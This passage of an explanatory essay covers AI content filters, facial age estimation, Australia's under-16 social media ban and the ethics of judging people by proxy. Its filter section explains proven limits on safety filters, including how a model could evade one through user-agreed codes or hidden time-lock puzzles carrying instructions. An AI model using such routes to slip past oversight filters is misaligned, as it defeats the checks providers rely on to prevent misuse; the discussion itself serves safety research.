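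This is good evidence that the method improves answers to the kinds of prompts people already send. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers took prompts from ordinary use and didn't pay people to break the new model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research, beyond OpenAI's, on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

The change gives the provider something much easier to observe, because a user can hide their intention but not the answer that the provider's own model writes. The provider still can't fully judge an answer's danger from its text, since the danger also depends on what the reader already knows and can do, and on what other answers they have collected.

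Under this approach, the nurse, the novelist and the poisoner all get the same reply. It may give the novelist all she needs, but the nurse may have to look up the exact figure elsewhere. OpenAI's policy tells the model to refuse someone who clearly states a wish to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. A poisoner can avoid that refusal by not revealing his intention.

### What theory rules out

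Some limits on filtering are mathematical. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters that judge a text by its meaning. One of their arguments applies Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every program a model might write by what the program would do. The theorem concerns ideal computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

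Their other main result concerns filters that see only the model's answer. It makes three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies.
2. The user may know a code that the filter doesn't.
3. If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version that the user can decode.

Suppose the filter allows some texts and forbids others. For any allowed text, some code turns a forbidden text into it, so the allowed text might be the forbidden one encoded. By the third assumption, the filter must then forbid the allowed text too. The only consistent filters therefore allow everything or forbid everything.

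The proof is valid, but it sets a very demanding standard. By that standard, a bread recipe is suspect because somebody might have agreed on a code in which it describes a poison. A provider would normally want to know how likely that is, and for most bread recipes it is extremely unlikely. The result also doesn't cover filters that read the request along with the answer or examine the model's internal workings, and the 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers does both. Glukhov and colleagues add that a filter which judges each text separately can't recognise a harmful whole made of harmless parts, though the user has to know how to put the parts together. They conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and also use measures such as monitoring and access controls.

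*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a limit on filters that are weaker than the model they protect. Most filters are, since running a second model of the same size on every request would be expensive. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for such a puzzle hidden in ordinary-looking text, solves it and obeys the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't tell that the text contains one. If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, no such filter can separate these harmful requests from harmless ones.

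If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, the result holds for much more powerful filters and under a weaker assumption. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filtering answers. For any model, they can define another model and a kind of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing power than either model.

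Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that its judgement has to be part of its intelligence. Their theorems show only that some models defeat every filter of a certain kind, and they admit that the models they construct may be contrived. Nobody would deliberately train a commercial model to solve hidden puzzles and obey them. They reply that security experts have dismissed contrived weaknesses before, including one in the cryptocurrency Ethereum that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason not to trust a filter completely, especially if the model itself might undermine it.

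These results rule out a guarantee that a filter will catch every case, but a filter could still catch 95% of the jailbreaks in a test. Partial protection can also add up when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a novice with help from an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the prototype's classifiers in place, they assume that the novice gets full help on 60% of steps and partial help, with a 50% chance of success, on the rest. The average chance of success per step then falls to 77%, and the chance of completing a ten-step project falls from 60% to 7%.

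Real novices can ask again when something goes wrong, so the true reduction would probably be smaller. It would also be smaller for a harm that takes only one answer, because someone like the man who wants to poison his uncle needs to get past the filter only once.

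## Telling minors from adults

A date of birth determines whether someone is under 16, so testers with reliable birth records can count exactly how often an age check is wrong. Hanaoka and colleagues did this for NIST with about eleven million photographs. Nobody could run the same test on harmful requests without first agreeing which requests were harmful, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

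### Four kinds of age check

The simplest kind of age assurance is declaration, in which a platform asks for a date of birth and accepts the answer. A child can lie without effort or penalty, so a declared age of 16 is weak evidence once children know what they gain by claiming it. Ofcom lists declaration among the methods that can't be highly effective, and eSafety tells Australian platforms in its guidance not to rely on it alone.

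In facial age estimation, a model estimates a person's age from a photograph or short video. The user doesn't have to give a name or own an identity document, and the operator doesn't have to keep the picture. Some developers have built models that only classify a person as over or under an age limit, but Hanaoka and colleagues found that these did no better than models that estimate an age.

A platform can infer a user's age from what the account does over time. Stanciuc reports in *Social media ban* (2026) that Meta's software scans posts, profiles and captions for clues such as birthday parties or school grades. These clues are only correlated with age, and a child who knows about them can leave them out.

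ChatGPT also infers age from behaviour. It restricts some content for users it predicts are minors but leaves their accounts open. OpenAI's model uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when it is active and what age the user gave. An adult can lift the restriction by passing a separate age check. A false alarm therefore harms the user less than losing the account would, so OpenAI can flag more doubtful cases.

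Inference is less suited to keeping children off a service. Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* reports Ofcom's objection that inference can begin only after a child has signed up and used the service for a while. In Australia, eSafety found that some platforms' models seemed to take months to flag an account with high confidence. A child who joined a few months before turning 16 could reach the minimum age before the model flagged the account.

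Verification compares a user's claim with a record, such as a passport or a bank's customer file. A passport gives the date of birth, so the check works as well the day before someone becomes an adult as it does ten years earlier. But the operator also has to establish that the record belongs to the person presenting it. Operators commonly compare the person's face with the photograph, which again relies on a proxy, but for identity rather than age. A digital credential can pass on the result of such a check without sharing the document.

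eSafety recommends combining these methods in what it calls a "waterfall". A platform might admit people whose faces look far older than 16, and ask those nearer the limit for a document or a bank check. This uses the face only where it is good evidence.

### What NIST measures

NIST's most familiar measure is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and actual age. If a system estimates that one 17-year-old is 14 and another is 20, the mean absolute error is three years. But if the age limit is 18, only the second estimate lets a minor through. Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using this measure to judge an age check, because it doesn't show how many estimates are much too high.

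NIST evaluates age checks by their error rates at a chosen cutoff, such as 25, the age used in the common "Challenge 25" policy. The false positive rate is the share of minors of a given age who pass without a second check. The false negative rate is the share of people above the age limit whom the system estimates to be under the cutoff.

Accuracy has improved since NIST first tested such systems in 2014. On the same collection of visa photographs, the best mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 in 2024, and five of the six algorithms tested that year beat 2014's best. By August 2025 NIST had tested many more algorithms. The rates below are for a selection of them under Challenge 25, on photographs taken in American immigration offices. Each rate is an average over both sexes and six regions of birth.

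| Algorithm | Passed at 14 | Passed at 15 | Passed at 16 | Passed at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, second entry | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Yoti, third entry | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Unissey | 4.7% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

Products differ so much that a claim about the accuracy of facial age estimation means little unless it names the algorithm. The ages of the minors tested matter nearly as much. Most of these systems passed 17-year-olds at several times the rate of 14-year-olds, so a company could report a low error rate for "14 to 17" by testing mostly 14-year-olds. Yoti's own 2023 figure works out to a miss rate of 0.07% for users aged 13 to 17 at a cutoff of 25. NIST's figures for Yoti's later entry range from 1.0% to 6.7%. NIST used different photographs and a different mix of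 people, so its results don't show that Yoti's figure was wrong, but a buyer who had seen only Yoti's figure would have expected far fewer errors.

Most of the algorithms also passed more girls than boys. Yoti's third entry passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys the same age. Pass rates also varied by region of birth, which NIST uses as a proxy for ethnicity. One algorithm from the company Innovatrics passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, but about 2% of those born in Eastern Europe.

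Raising the cutoff reduces these errors. At a cutoff of 28, Yoti's third entry passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds instead of 6.7%, and Idemia's second passed 0.7% instead of 1.9%.

The newest algorithms are better still. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* puts the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate in May 2026 at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, for an algorithm from Dermalog. This rate can't safely be compared directly with those in the table, because the rates vary so much with age and sex. Differences between demographic groups were also shrinking among the newest entries, according to the report.

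All these results come from photographs that officials had taken for other purposes. Algorithms generally did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, which had poorer lighting and turned heads, than on office photographs of similar people. A child's selfie may be more like the webcam pictures. The main tests also leave out disguises, cosmetics and repeat attempts at the camera.

### Choosing a cutoff for a limit of 16

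A limit of 16 is harder to enforce by face than a limit of 18 with a cutoff of 25, because an equally wide margin would cover nearly everyone of school age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's estimates are correct on average at every age but scatter around the true age in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. Its mean absolute error would be about two years, which few of the algorithms in NIST's 2025 report matched on people aged 18 to 24. If *a* is a person's exact age and *T* is the cutoff, the chance of passing is

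1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 2.5),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. For a 15-year-old and a cutoff of 16, *z* is 0.4 and the chance of passing is 34%.

| Cutoff | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who don't pass |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34% | 34% |
| 17 | 21% | 50% |
| 18 | 12% | 66% |
| 19 | 5% | 79% |

A cutoff of 19 keeps out nearly all 15-year-olds but also rejects about 79% of 17-year-olds, who are entitled to an account. A seven-year margin, as in Challenge 25, would put the cutoff at 23. Fewer than one 15-year-old in 1,000 would then pass, but 99% of 17-year-olds would need some other proof of age.

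The system does much better with younger children. A 10-year-old would pass a cutoff of 16 less than 1% of the time. Estimation can therefore keep most young children off a platform even if it sorts people aged 14 to 17 poorly.

Allowing several tries makes a low cutoff weaker, though by less than if the tries were independent. A 15-year-old with a 34% chance of passing each try would have a 1 − 0.66³, or about 71%, chance of passing at least one of three independent tries. The actual chance is lower because someone who looks older than they are in one photograph will usually look older in the next. Only the error from lighting, angle or expression changes between tries.

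Suppose the lasting part of the error has a standard deviation of 2.4 years and the changing part 0.7, for a combined 2.5 (2.4² + 0.7² = 2.5²). A 15-year-old's chance of passing is still 34% on the first try, but it rises only to about 43% after three tries and 51% after ten. If the tries were independent, it would reach 99% after ten.

Children vary widely around those averages. A 15-year-old whose face consistently looks 13 has almost no chance of passing, however often she tries. One whose face looks 15.8 has about a 39% chance on each try and will almost certainly pass within ten. Unlimited tries therefore mainly help children close to the cutoff, which for a limit of 16 includes many 14- and 15-year-olds.

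### Australia's first year

Before its under-16 social media ban took effect in December 2025, the Australian government paid for a trial of age-assurance tools. According to The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*, the testing firm KJR tried the tools on more than 1,000 people and concluded in 2025 that they could work if platforms chose and used them carefully. The trial also found that facial estimation made more errors near the age of 16. Some advisers warned that the trial hadn't tested how people would get round the checks in practice, for example by typing a false birthday.

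eSafety's findings in March 2026 were mostly about how platforms used the tools. At least one platform had told users who had already declared an age under 16 that they could take a check to change it. The stated reason was to help people who had entered the wrong age by mistake. But it also gave every honest 14- and 15-year-old a chance to benefit from an error, and eSafety thought platforms must have known that many would.

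Some platforms allowed ten or more tries at the same check, although the technology's suppliers generally recommend no more than five. Others, when they suspected a user was under 16, repeated the check the user had already passed. In the invented example, a 15-year-old who has passed once will pass a second estimate about 83% of the time, so repeating it would catch only about one in six. A document or bank check would be much more useful, because its errors have little to do with how old someone looks.

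Parents also had trouble reporting a child's account. Some platforms demanded a lawyer's letter or similar proof that they were the child's parent, but didn't ask for equivalent proof from someone vouching that a child was 16. Some platforms that blocked a child for entering a birth date that made them under 16 lifted the block within hours, so the child could try again the next day with a different date.

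In a follow-up test reported in July 2026, testers from KJR opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms covered by the law, giving an age of 16 each time. None of the nine asked for proof of age, but the tenth, the live-streaming service Kick, refused to open an account without it. This is strong evidence that most of the platforms weren't checking ages at sign-up, but weaker evidence about their use of behaviour to infer age, since the testers' accounts may have shown no signs of belonging to a child.

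### Accounts removed and children still using them

The Australian government said in June that platforms had removed more than five million accounts, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Surveys in the same period found that most children were still on social media. Both can be true because the first figure is a number of accounts and the second is a share of children.

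The number of accounts removed can exceed the number of children who left. A child with three accounts who loses two adds two to the number of removals but still has an account. Some of the removed accounts had already been inactive. Where one account gave access to several services, some platforms had to close it off on a service its owner had never used.

eSafety is also following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. The early results compare answers from before the rule with answers about three months after it. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) adds that the later account figure comes from 803 children, aged 10 to 15.

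| Share of children | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used a platform without having an account (the difference) | 33.5% | 39.4% |

The share of children with accounts fell by 10.3 percentage points from 52.4%, which eSafety describes as a reduction of around 20%. The share who used a platform fell by only 4.4 points. The 5.9-point difference matches a rise in the share who used a platform without their own account. These children might have watched videos without logging in or borrowed someone else's account. These are net changes, so they don't show what any particular child did.

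Australian law bars platforms from letting children under 16 have accounts, but it doesn't bar them from showing those children content. A 13-year-old who watches videos without logging in is therefore not a failure of the age checks, though a parent who hoped the law would keep her off the platform may feel that it has failed. Account ownership is a better measure than use of whether age checks work, though use better reflects how much children's lives have changed.

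Survey results also depend on who answers. In eSafety's earlier survey of parents of children aged 8 to 15, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%, a larger drop than children themselves reported. The parent survey also covered younger children, who may be less likely to have accounts, but parents may also not know about their children's accounts. eSafety's longer study found that parents had become less aware of social media use by girls and by children aged 10 to 12.

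According to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026), a British study found that 85% of Australian 12- to 15-year-olds were still on social media three months into the ban. That is close to eSafety's 81.5%, and its sample left out the youngest children. A survey by the British charity the Molly Rose Foundation found that more than 60% of the 12- to 15-year-olds who had accounts before the ban still had access to at least one platform. The 85% and 60% figures can't be compared to work out how many children dropped out between the surveys, because the first is a share of all children that age and the second is a share of those who already had accounts.

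### Enforcing the Australian rule

A child's age is exact, but platforms have a less exact duty to take "reasonable steps". Whether a step is reasonable depends on its cost, its effectiveness and what else the platform could have done. To win a penalty in court, eSafety has to show that a platform's systems were inadequate, not just that children have accounts.

In March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on some of them by the middle of the year. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let the regulator demand documents, including from companies that sell age checks or run app stores. On 20 October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that eSafety was using new powers to prepare a Federal Court case against the five services, but it hadn't yet filed one. Australia's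 highest court was also hearing challenges to the law itself, ABC News reported on 3 November in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

Meta says it is complying and has removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it judged to belong to children under 16. It wants phone operating systems or app stores to check age once and send every platform the same signal. Apple already offers apps an age range for the device's user. eSafety noted that some platforms hadn't adopted such signals, even though they had argued for years that app stores should do more.

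### Britain

British law has so far focused on keeping under-18s away from pornography and some other harmful material. Since July 2025, services that allow such material have had to use "highly effective" age checks. The share of children who had encountered such a check rose from 25% to 43% between July 2025 and January 2026.

Ofcom concluded in its July 2026 report that circumvention "appears low", but warned that children may not report all of it. It also found that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no age check. Many sites that introduced checks lost visitors, while some without checks gained them. A child who moves to an unchecked site may end up with the same access as one who fools a classifier.

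Ofcom is more critical of social media. It found that age-inference systems varied in performance and may have failed to identify large numbers of children. Some services had also left out steps in its guidance, such as a challenge age or liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

*Kids outsmart social media age checks by drawing fake moustaches* (Lee, 2026) reports on a survey of children by Internet Matters, a British organisation that advises families about online safety. It found that 46% thought age checks were easy to bypass and 32% said they had done it, while 17% called the checks difficult (Euronews, 2026). The methods the children described included false birth dates, other people's identity documents and videos of other people's faces.

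The disagreement with Ofcom may be smaller than it looks. Someone who typed a false birth date into a social media site has bypassed an age check in the ordinary sense, but not what Ofcom calls a highly effective one. Many children will have met only the weaker kind. A question about bypassing "age checks" covers both kinds, so the 32% figure can't be used to estimate how often children defeat facial estimation or a document check. Ofcom's own evidence on circumvention also depends partly on what children choose to admit.

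The British government plans its own ban on certain social media services for under-16s and expects it to take effect in spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) looks at how to check that users are at least 16. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that Ofcom backed four kinds of check and that many adults would have to take one too. Ofcom had already ruled out inferring age from behaviour as a way to check this.

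### How children get past

A child can keep an account if nobody checks her age or if a check misjudges her undisguised face. She can also give a false age, disguise her face or show someone else's, borrow a document, or appear to be in another country. The best evidence on how often each happens comes from children's answers in eSafety's study, which Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports.

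| Kind of failure | What the children reported |
|---|---|
| No check made | Just over half kept an account because the platform hadn't asked them to prove their age |
| False declaration | 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or over |
| Error by a check | 18.2% said a check had wrongly confirmed that they were 16 or over |
| Disguised or substituted face, or borrowed document | 12% had tried one of these |
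| Apparent change of country | 7.4% had used a virtual private network (VPN) |

The answers overlap, since a false birth date works best where nobody checks it. Some of the lies also dated from years earlier. eSafety gives the example of a child who claimed to be 14 when she was 12. Two years later, the platform lists her as 16, although she has given it no new information.

Missing checks and false declarations are clearly the most common failures in these figures. Errors by a check come next, and that group probably includes children who passed only after several tries as well as those who passed the first time. Disguises, borrowed documents and VPNs are less common, and the 12% figure counts attempts whether or not they succeeded. A further 10.9% said their parents had helped them, which could involve any of these methods, and 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one.

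The low figure for disguises doesn't show that facial checks are hard to fool. In the standard model of strategic classification, people make no more effort than they need to, so children who aren't asked for proof of age have no reason to disguise themselves. If platforms checked everyone at sign-up, more children would have a reason to try. Some would give up, as British children often seem to when a pornography site checks their age, but we can't predict how many from the present figures.

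VPNs make a user appear to be in another country, where the rule may not apply. Their use rose sharply in Britain after the pornography rules took effect. According to the British government's study, *Children’s circumvention behaviours online*, it is unclear whether children or adults caused the rise. A survey by Childnet, a British charity, found little change in children's use of VPNs, although many people had assumed that children were responsible. In the survey, 10% of children said they used one to see content considered unsuitable for their age. Adults who don't want to show a stranger their face or passport also have a reason to use one.

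Stories about children who fooled a camera get more attention than missing checks do, but they are harder to verify. In the best-known one, from Internet Matters, a mother said her 12-year-old son drew a moustache on his face and a platform then verified him as 15. If that is right, he would still have failed a check for 16. The story also doesn't show that the moustache made the difference, since nobody reported what the system would have estimated without it. With the invented error of 2.5 years, the system would estimate an undisguised 12-year-old's age as 15 or older about 12% of the time.

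Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation spoof, VPN bypass claims called into question* describes a dispute over another case. A 13-year-old Australian told the BBC that she had passed Snapchat's age check with a photograph of her mother. K-ID, which supplies the check, called this "extremely improbable" because its software can detect still images. The chief executive of Yoti, a competitor, pointed out that standard tests of such software begin with photographs, and that a product has to detect all of them to pass the basic level. The BBC hadn't given the companies details of the case before publishing, and it remains unclear whether anyone confirmed the girl's account.

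The companies have a commercial interest in the answer, but their argument is a good reason to doubt that a printed or displayed photograph often gets past a properly tested product. It is a weaker reason to doubt that such a photograph ever works on a platform, because laboratory tests measure what liveness detection can catch when it is switched on, and some operators have left it out. Britain fined the pornography company AVS Group at least £1 million for an age check that had no liveness detection.

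## What errors cost honest people, and whether judging by proxy wrongs them

An age check that keeps out 15-year-olds also burdens people who are entitled to pass. A rejected 17-year-old has to find a document, and an adult may have to send a picture of her face to a company she has never heard of. If both get in eventually, the platform's error rate doesn't include them.

### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proposed a measure of these costs. The social burden of a classifier is the least that a qualified person would have to spend to pass it, averaged over all qualified people. If *c*(*x*, *x*′) is again the cost of changing features *x* into *x*′, the burden is

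E[min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1],

where *y* = 1 means that the person is qualified, and the minimum is over every *x*′ that passes. Someone who finds the cost too high and gives up still counts.

Suppose there are 40 qualified people, one at each whole score from 60 to 99, and each extra point costs 0.1, as in the earlier example where the designer moved the cutoff from 60 to 70. A second group has the same scores, but each extra point costs its members 0.2.

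| Cutoff | Burden at 0.1 per point | Burden at 0.2 per point | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| 70 | 0.1375 | 0.275 | 0.1375 |

Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern holds under a broad class of assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what the operator measures. Compared with the cutoff that would be best if nobody gamed it, any cutoff that is more accurate once people do game it also puts a heavier burden on qualified people. Standard strategic classification recommends the cutoff that is most accurate for the operator, which is also the most burdensome of those worth considering. They suggest that operators should usually choose a cutoff between these two. A disaster charity, for example, can't let fakers use up its supplies, but the people who most need help may be least able to prove it.

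The trade-off holds as long as the operator can only change the rule. The random audits described earlier can avoid it, because they make faking riskier without requiring anything of most qualified people.

The gap between the two groups also grows with the cutoff. At 70, qualified members of the second group who start between 60 and 64 fail because they would have to spend more than passing is worth. No qualified member of the first group fails. In the second group, someone who starts at 65 spends enough to pass, while someone who starts at 64 gives up. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that every fixed cutoff breaks the principle that similar people should get similar results.

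Raising a score is easier for some people than for others. Rich people can buy followers on social media, for instance, and poorer students often know less about how colleges choose. Even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, a group can carry a heavier burden if its qualified members start with lower scores. In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the cutoff would add more to Black borrowers' burden. The researchers used real scores but had to assume how hard it is to raise one.

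*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs as a remedy can leave both groups worse off on average, though not that it usually does. The subsidy makes faking cheaper as well, so the operator responds with a stricter rule, which can harm people more than the subsidy helps them. Podimata describes a related result called "fairness reversal", in which a rule designed to equalise outcomes between groups becomes less equal than an ordinary one after people adapt. This can happen when the designers achieved equality by turning away more of the advantaged group instead of admitting more of the other.

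### Expecting too much gaming

A designer who overestimates how much people will game a rule harms honest people. If nobody games it, a cutoff of 70 rejects every qualified person who scores between 60 and 69 without keeping out any fakers.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) showed that the standard model errs in this direction. That model assumes that everyone who could profitably fake does so, and does it perfectly. The paper compared it with every model of behaviour that meets two conditions: nobody puts more into changing their features than passing is worth to them, and lowering the cutoff never makes anyone fail who would have passed. For a single score, and under mild assumptions, a designer who relies on the standard model sets a cutoff at least as high as under any of the others, and so imposes at least as heavy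 a burden.

Real people don't seem to be like that. If they were, scores would pile up at the cutoff. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, but scores didn't pile up there in data from 2003. Marks did pile up at the pass line in New York's high school exit exams, because teachers were raising marks that fell just short. This stopped after the state reformed marking. In a field experiment in Kenya, researchers paid people if an app guessed that they had a high income. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who didn't see it often changed in the wrong direction.

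The standard model may therefore fit insiders who know the rule and control the score, as those teachers did, better than it fits ordinary applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong cutoff, and it leads to less strict rules. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) similarly allows for people who fear losses more than they value gains or who misjudge their chance of approval.

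### Looping effects

Classification can also change people who aren't trying to pass a test. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the "looping effect" in *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books. People react to a classification, and their reactions change what members of the class are like, so the experts' knowledge goes out of date. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Their patients had two or three personalities at first, but within a decade the average was 17, and having many had become a standard symptom. Hacking thinks the diagnosis had created a new "way to be a person", and he doesn't accuse the patients of faking.

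With proxies the loop can be simpler. Suppose the guards in a shop watch anyone with a rucksack, and that 100 honest customers and 10 thieves carry one. When 80 of the honest customers find out, they start leaving theirs at home. If the thieves don't, a third of the people with rucksacks are now thieves, up from one in eleven. The guards could fairly conclude that a rucksack is a better sign of theft than before. False alarms have also fallen from 100 to 20. But 80 people have given up something harmless, and the other 20, who may need to carry tools or medicine, look more suspicious than before. The civilians in North Waziristan who stopped gathering for funerals suffered a much greater loss of the same kind.

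The meaning can also shift the other way, as in the earlier example where drug sellers stopped using the code word "lemons" but the platform kept flagging posts about fruit.

### Whether a correct guess can wrong someone

Some critics object to proxies even when they are accurate and cost honest people little. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a claim to treatment that depends on what they themselves are or have done.
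2. Someone who acts on a proxy treats a person according to what others with the same features are or have done.
3. Acting on a proxy therefore wrongs that person, even if the guess is right.

JURIST's *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?* (2026) makes a similar case against tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera argues that these tools infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate wouldn't solve the problem.

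Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* discusses the case of Charles Shonubi, in which an American appeal court applied something like the first premise. Officers had caught Shonubi smuggling heroin on one trip, and the sentencing judge found that he had made eight. Prosecutors estimated the total amount of heroin for sentencing from what other smugglers at the same airport had carried. The appeal court rejected the estimate because the figures described drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi.

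The first premise is harder to interpret. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson points out that the US Supreme Court relies on the idea of treating people as individuals but has said almost nothing about what it means. Taking more personal details into account can't be enough, because a tool with hundreds of variables could tailor a criminal sentence more closely than a judge with a few broad categories and still be reasoning from other people's behaviour. The premise also seems too strong for some decisions. According to Harvard Magazine, Schauer observes that most people accept car insurers setting premiums by group.

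Schauer's main reply is to the second premise. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that all judgement generalises, including judgement that seems to be about one person. Data Responsibly, a set of course slides, quotes his remark that "seemingly direct observation" involves inference. A guard who sees a man put a bottle inside his coat and walk past the till concludes that he is stealing, because people who do that usually are. A jury believes an eyewitness because people with a clear view are usually right. If reasoning from other cases wronged people, the guard and the jury would wrong the people they judge. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, adds that Schauer considers classification inevitable and often desirable.

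He seems right that the argument proves too much as it stands. The critic can still object, more narrowly, to acting on evidence that would have been no different if the person were innocent. If the man had put the bottle back, the guard would have seen something else, but the share of men his age who steal would have been the same. The narrower objection applies to a rule that counts all military-age men as fighters, but hardly to facial age estimation, because a 15-year-old's face would probably look different if she were 25.

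### The gatecrasher

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen invented a case in which a court has only statistics. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. There were no tickets, and nobody can say whether he paid or climbed over the fence. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than false, and the chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%. Yet most people think it would be unjust for him to lose. The organisers could also sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect again from the 499 who paid.

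Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, replies that a court asks whether someone committed a particular act, not whether he has done something wrong at some point. There were 501 separate fraudulent entries, and the chance that this man made any given one of them is one in 1,000. Similarly, a man who boasts that he committed one of ten burglaries, without saying which, can't be convicted of any of them on that evidence alone.

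This may not resolve Cohen's version, in which the organisers want only the admission money. Whether the man owes it doesn't obviously depend on when or where he climbed the fence. Schauer also accepts that his reply doesn't cover another well-known case, in which a bus causes an accident and the only evidence about its owner is that one company runs most of the buses on the route. The reply also wouldn't help with a status such as being under 16, where there is no act to specify.

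The philosopher Sarah Moss offers a different explanation in a 2022 paper discussed in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. She argues that legal proof requires knowledge. To know that the man didn't pay, a court would have to rule out that he is one of the 499 who did. A witness who saw him on the fence could rule that out, but the statistics can't, because they fit him equally well whether he paid or not. On this view, even a 99% probability might not be enough to punish someone if it came from statistics alone.

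Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, rejects Moss's account because it depends on a moral rule that he thinks we shouldn't accept. The rule is roughly that we should keep in mind, when forming beliefs about people, that they may be exceptions. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further, arguing that statistics should be enough even for a criminal conviction. It notes that critics seldom claim that leaving statistics out makes verdicts more accurate. In the rodeo case, leaving them out would make verdicts slightly less accurate, because letting every spectator off produces 501 wrong verdicts, while making every spectator pay produces 499.

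Demanding better evidence can also wrong other people. *Justice in epistemic gaps* (Ross 2021) considers lawsuits over harmful drugs and industrial negligence in which the victim can't show which of several possible culprits caused the injury. If courts never accept statistics, every culprit may escape liability and the victim may get nothing.

### Killing, refusing and asking for identification

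The strength of the objection depends on what happens to the person. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, Jorgensen suggests that the evidence someone needs before acting depends on the stakes of a mistake. Relying on statistics raises those stakes because it puts everyone with the same features at risk. Evidence from a person's own voluntary behaviour can lower the stakes.

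The objection to judging by proxy is weakest against asking for identification. A shop that asks customers who look under 25 for a passport uses their appearance to decide whom to ask, and anyone who shows one is then judged by their actual age. Repeated requests can still become a burden if they always fall on the same people. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* discusses a judge who mistook a Black defence lawyer for a defendant, and argues that constant suspicion is just as heavy a burden when the statistics behind it are accurate.

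Whether refusing to answer a question judges the asker by proxy depends on the reason for the refusal. An AI provider that withholds an answer from everyone because it is dangerous hasn't judged anyone. A provider that refused only people whose dialect or account history resembled a criminal's would be judging them by what others did, and most of them would have no way to correct that judgment.

The objection is strongest against killing, since the person can't produce better evidence afterwards. It needs some adjustment for war, where soldiers may attack an enemy conscript who has never harmed anyone, but he still has to be a soldier, and his age and sex don't establish that. Norway's standard for attacks is "more likely than not", which is also the civil standard in the rodeo case. If a probability of 50.1% isn't enough to make a man pay for his seat, it is hard to see how it could be enough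 to justify killing him. A soldier could answer that waiting for better evidence might get him killed, while the organisers would lose only the price of a seat. That answer doesn't apply to an uncrewed weapon unless it is protecting people.

### Who should have to avoid looking suspicious

Some mistakes will happen under any rule, so somebody has to bear the risk of them. Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, compares two such mistakes. In one, a man follows a woman at night and rushes at her in an alley, meaning only to frighten her, and she tasers him. In the other, a very reliable source wrongly tells a dignitary that a visitor is an assassin, and she tasers him when he comes to shake her hand. Most people think only the visitor has been wronged, even though the dignitary may have had better evidence than the woman in the alley.

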